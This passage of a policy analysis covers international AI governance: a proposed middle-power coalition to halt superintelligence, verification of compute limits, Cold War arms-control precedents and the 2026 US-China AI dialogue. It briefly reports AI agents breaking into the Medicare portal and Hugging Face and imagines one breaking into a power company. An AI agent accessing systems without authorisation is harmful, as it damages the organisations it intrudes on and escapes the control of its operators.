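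A UN institution could not inspect American or Chinese laboratories without permission. Middle powers can still prepare for a time when both governments want a third party to do the inspections. They could train inspectors, develop tests that neither side wrote and offer to host talks. The United States and the Soviet Union began their first talks on limiting strategic weapons in Helsinki in 1969, although Finland had no power to make either attend. The UN also has an independent scientific panel on AI, which published its first thematic brief in September. The panel's findings could give smaller governments evidence that doesn't come from AI companies.

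### A coalition against superintelligence

Some writers think middle powers should try to stop the race rather than adapt to it. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* starts from what it calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a weaker state allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner will respect its independence. The wager fails if the winner doesn't, and also if the superpower loses control of its own artificial superintelligence (ASI). The paper therefore proposes that middle powers form a coalition to try to stop anyone from building ASI.

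Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside the coalition. If a country crossed an agreed limit on dangerous AI research, members would raise the penalties together, from stricter export controls to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right to self-defence. Acting together would make it harder for a superpower to punish one member as an example to the rest.

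The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's output and 20 per cent of its population. Together, the EU and India would just meet both conditions, with roughly 21 per cent of output and 23 per cent of population. But India has signed Washington's November declaration and was not among the first to sign the September call. The 20 countries whose leaders signed first have roughly 15 per cent of output and only 6 per cent of population. They agreed to explore an institution, not to impose an embargo.

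The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that a halt could work even if some countries didn't join, provided the coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers control some of these resources. But American companies design most of the chips and run the largest clouds, so a coalition without the United States would be much less able to detect or stop a secret project.

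The other difficulty, which the proposal acknowledges, is timing. A superpower that thought ASI was many years away might give in to sanctions, since it would suffer for a long time before gaining anything. If it expected ASI within two years, it might accept even complete isolation for a chance of winning. The coalition would then have to give up or threaten force against a nuclear power. The coalition would be strongest now, but few governments currently believe in the danger enough to join.

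### Small leverage and extra racers

Some doubt that middle powers can act together. In September, GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?* noted that they often disagree and lack the coercive power of the United States or China. France had just held up the EU's sanctions on Russia to get one Russian oligarch off the list, and Luxembourg then demanded the removal of another. Sanctions on AI would be much more expensive, and every member would have a company it wanted to protect.

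The same article gives a counterexample. After trade talks collapsed in August, the United States put a 50 per cent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it. Carney said Washington had wanted to restrict Canada's freedom to make new trade alliances. Canada showed that a middle power can refuse an American demand if it is willing to bear the economic losses, though Canada depends on the United States more for frontier AI than for its factories.

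Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that middle powers succeed more often on narrow issues and when they avoid confronting the great powers directly. Compulsory incident reports meet both conditions, unlike a joint embargo on AI, which meets neither. Australia is considering such reports, Britain is considering a law, and OpenAI says it would accept them.

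Another objection is that national programmes would make the race worse, since in the formal models discussed earlier, competitors usually take less care when there are more of them. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) also suggests that arms races may follow if governments focus on their rivals' relative power in AI. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a follower that stayed four months behind and released its models openly would put the Americans "on a clock", because anything dangerous they built would be available to everyone four months later.

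This is a good argument against an allied frontier project that gives its models away. It is much weaker against Noetra or a hospital system, because a developer far behind the leaders, or working on something else, gives the leaders no reason to skip a test. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends aiming for wide and safe use of AI and leaving the largest models to others. A country that did so would still depend on foreign companies for the best systems, but it would not add to the danger, and it could ask for stricter testing without weakening a frontier laboratory of its own.

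## What rivals can agree on while they compete

Middle powers can develop tests and train inspectors, but only the United States and China can limit what their own laboratories and armed forces build. Rivals have agreed on limits before without becoming friends. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty on long-range missiles in 1972, while they were backing opposite sides in the Vietnam War. But such agreements are unusual, and most rivals have kept arming even when a deal would have saved both of them money.

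### Why rivals rarely limit their weapons

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that a state won't limit its weapons unless it can check that its rival is doing the same, and that allowing such checks can endanger a state. Inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also learn where a country keeps its weapons and how to destroy them.

Suppose inspectors must see 60 per cent of a country's military sites to catch cheating in time. If the country becomes easy to attack only once its rival has seen 80 per cent, the two sides can agree on a figure in between. If it becomes easy to attack at 40 per cent, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, even if neither intends to cheat.

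Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. After 1991, Iraq had to let UN inspectors search for banned weapons. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed the country, reportedly using information from the inspections to choose some of their targets. Although Iraq had destroyed most of its banned weapons by then, it still had good reason to fear the inspectors.

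In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Inspectors need to see more when military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones, and they see more secrets in the process when the technology is closely tied to the rest of the economy and the armed forces.

Uranium enrichment has only the first problem. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside the plant. But enrichment takes place in a few specialised buildings, and a visit reveals little else about the country. AI has both problems. A data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an air force on the same day. This is why Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the "dead zone" described earlier.

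### Whether an ASI project would look different

Inspectors could enforce a ban on building ASI only if they could recognise an attempt. Katzke and Futerman think a national project would be hard to hide, but finding a data centre is much easier than learning what its chips are doing. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts about sabotage therefore also apply to a ban.

Inspectors with access to the building could learn more. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, while chips that answer customers' questions can work in small groups. Inspectors could therefore often tell training from ordinary use by the traffic between chips. But developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding its successes. Most of the computing in that process goes into producing answers, so it looks a lot like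 serving customers.

Even a test that perfectly detected AI training would not show whether a project was aimed at ASI. A company might train a model to write software for customers and then find that the model could design its own successor. Negotiators would probably have to limit something that inspectors can measure, such as the computing power used in one training run. Such a limit would also stop some useful work, and it would weaken as training methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, after three years a run at the limit would achieve what had once needed eight times as much computing power.

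Ben Harack and colleagues are fairly optimistic about checking such limits. In "Verification for International AI Governance" (2025), they conclude that many agreements could be verified without speculative new technology, even assuming that states will try hard both to cheat and to protect their secrets.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to check how a developer trained a model in 2023. Chips would save occasional fingerprints of the model during training, and the developer would declare how it had trained the model. Inspectors would then repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training and check whether the results matched the fingerprints. If 5 per cent of the declared pieces were false, repeating ten would catch at least one false piece about 40 per cent of the time, and repeating 50 would catch one about 92 per cent of the time.

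The two governments could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by doing the checks on sealed machines that both had examined and that reported only whether the results matched. This would not catch a country that trained its model on undeclared chips, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips each country had.

### Four Cold War cases

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control all dangerous atomic work, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and inspections later.

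The Baruch Plan for controlling atomic weapons failed largely because no order of steps protected both sides. The United States wanted Soviet territory opened to inspectors while it still had its own bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, it would have had to give them up before it could look for a secret Soviet bomb project, which did exist. Aschenbrenner's proposal to win first and negotiate afterwards has the same problem, because China would have to accept limits while the United States kept its advantage.

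In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, which required neither side to disarm or admit inspectors. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, the American government had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. The hotline connected Washington and Moscow by teleprinter, and staff tested it every hour. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the fighting were going to help the ship. The message was useful because Johnson knew what his own forces were doing and that somebody in Moscow would read it.

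Weeks after the hotline agreement, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory, for example by collecting radioactive dust, but small underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Khrushchev, who feared spying, would accept no more than three. They therefore banned only the tests they could detect without inspectors, and continued testing underground for more than 25 years.

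The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire kind of weapon but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

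The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, because it saw little military use for them. It therefore gave up little by joining, and the convention did nothing to stop a government that did see a use for them. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections, partly because inspectors might learn the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories. Biology and AI both have the two problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

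### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Both governments published that commitment.

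Trump and Xi agreed to new safety talks in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' argument that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Washington to attend, but also a reason for Beijing to say very little. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off can affect talks as well as inspections.

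The next talks took place in September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, as part of US-China trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the talks. At the summit, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Yet the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

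In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgement in command. He also warned that their interests would not always coincide.

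Six days later, the Commerce Department issued the rule against Chinese companies renting advanced chips abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had written it. China was therefore discussing AI safety with an official whose staff had just helped restrict Chinese access to chips.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's news agency said only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

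The leaders were willing to put other promises in writing. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Bessent may have described the AI conversation accurately, but China has not publicly committed to what he described. The 2024 commitment covered only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer because both governments published it.

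*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that China and the United States had scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November. There appears to be no public report that it took place. The officials may have met privately or postponed the meeting.

On 4 December China's foreign ministry accused the United States of using export controls to create a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Beijing has also proposed restricting exports of Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data. If both governments want to keep such tools from spreading, they could compare which ones they restrict, though each might use the rules mainly against the other.

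Because the AI dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, it could end with them. The current trade truce runs out in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China has broken off security talks over other disputes before. In July 2024, it suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

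### Five options, from easiest to hardest

| Option | What each side gives up | How the other could check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Some secrecy about its own failures | Compare the notice with its own records of the incident | Both governments have agreed to a channel but have published no rules for it |
| Shared testing practice | Some knowledge of what its testers look for | Repeat the tests on any models it can obtain | Bessent expected an exchange, and neither side has announced one |
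| Human control of military decisions | Some speed in battle | Almost impossible from outside | Published for nuclear weapons in 2024, unwritten for other operations |
| Caps on compute | The United States gives up part of its lead in chips, and China the chance to build more | Count chips, visit data centres and repeat pieces of training | Neither government is publicly proposing one |
| Moratorium on ASI | The chance to win | The same methods, plus a watch on researchers and smaller laboratories | Speaker Johnson has ruled out any moratorium on AI development, and Beijing has neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace |

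Incident notices come first because a government can benefit from them even if it trusts nothing else its rival says. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would currently reassure the other in such a case.

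A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI took at least 83 days to tell Australia that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare portal. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the United States and China would first need rules making their companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. No federal law yet requires American AI companies to report such incidents, although California's law does. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but those rules were not written for AI agents.

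Experts also disagree about what should count as an incident. Triolo would include an AI agent's unauthorised access to websites in either country, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A low threshold would produce many embarrassing reports, but it would give officials practice before an emergency.

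The channel has two further weaknesses. A state that attacked on purpose could claim that its AI had acted by accident, and the victim might be unable to prove otherwise. A government may also refuse to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Shared testing practices could help each country find dangerous abilities in its own models without handing over the models. But a detailed test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information. The two countries would also gain different things, because American officials can download most of the leading Chinese models and test them thoroughly, as they did with DeepSeek's, while China can't do the same with closed American models. China would have to accept the companies' own results or ask for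 access, which Washington would be unlikely to allow.

A limit on military AI would be harder to trust, because an observer can't tell from a missile's flight whether an officer approved the launch. Records could show that somebody pressed a button but not whether that person had time to think, and no armed force would show its battle records to an enemy. Centrum.cz asks whether an officer would have to approve each attack or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what would count as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance.

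Like the Biological Weapons Convention, such a promise mainly binds those who would have held back anyway. It has the best chance of holding for nuclear weapons, because leaders have strong reasons of their own to keep the decision to use them. It has less chance in a drone battle, where a side could lose its aircraft by pausing for seconds. In September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The command wouldn't break the promise as Bessent described it, but it shows where the United States expects to need speed.

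Caps on compute are the first option on the list that would slow anyone down, and the United States and China would have to agree on the numbers. Because the United States has far more AI chips, an equal cap at China's level would leave most American chips idle, while a freeze at current levels would keep China permanently behind. In 1922 Japan accepted a treaty that allowed it three tons of large warships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, but it came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw. A cap on the size of a single training run might be easier to accept, because neither country would have to switch off chips it already had.

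Inspectors would also need a reliable starting count of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, according to Gulf News. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which a count of data centres in China would miss. American export controls slow China's progress now, but they also encourage China to make more of its own chips, which will make it harder for American officials to estimate the total from sales records.

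A moratorium would require all of this and would also require each government to give up the chance of winning. In the formal models, how sure each government must be that the other will comply depends on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be. Some American politicians want a halt. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for pausing advanced AI development and banning ASI, according to VOA. But Chan considers any arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for now, according to The Straits Times.

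The agreements that are easiest to reach would do the least to slow a race. A warning about a rogue AI agent may prevent a war without making anyone's next model safer. Still, a channel for sharing such warnings would need company reports and trained staff, which a stricter agreement could also use. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline less than two months before they signed the test ban, though the Cuban missile crisis had made both agreements easier to reach. But a modest agreement may satisfy people who would otherwise have demanded more. After the test ban ended most of the radioactive fallout, public pressure weakened while both superpowers continued to test underground.

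### How race framing shortens the list

Bessent says the understanding on military AI has "nothing to do with competition". By separating the two, the administration can talk to China while still promising to beat it. It can agree on notices, testing practice and a loose military promise, but not on a cap on compute or a moratorium, because both would slow the United States down, which the administration sees as letting China catch up.

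Trump makes a similar distinction. After Shenzhen he said he was open to reasonable rules, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd. He announced "joint guardrails" with China and, at the same press conference, repeated that whoever wins SI wins. An official who takes that remark literally has no reason to consider a limit that would delay both countries equally, even if it made both safer.

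Race framing also weakens the easier options. Bessent said in the same interview that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". This is wrong, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal earlier in the year. An incident channel works only if each government is willing to tell its rival when one of its own companies has caused harm. That is harder for an administration that tells the public that only the other side's AI is dangerous.

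Chan argues that the framing can help too, because Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks. That would explain why he has agreed to a dialogue even though he dismisses fears of an AI takeover. But if that freedom depends on the lead, he may lose it as the race gets closer and an agreement becomes more urgent. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's modest results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He also said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

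Inspection would still be difficult even if both governments stopped talking about a race. They could start working on the problem now, without slowing anyone down, by having engineers from both countries build the sealed machines and test them on old models whose details are already public. This would show whether the methods work before anyone has to depend on them, and it would commit neither government to a cap. Bessent's account of the dialogue's aims does not include such work.
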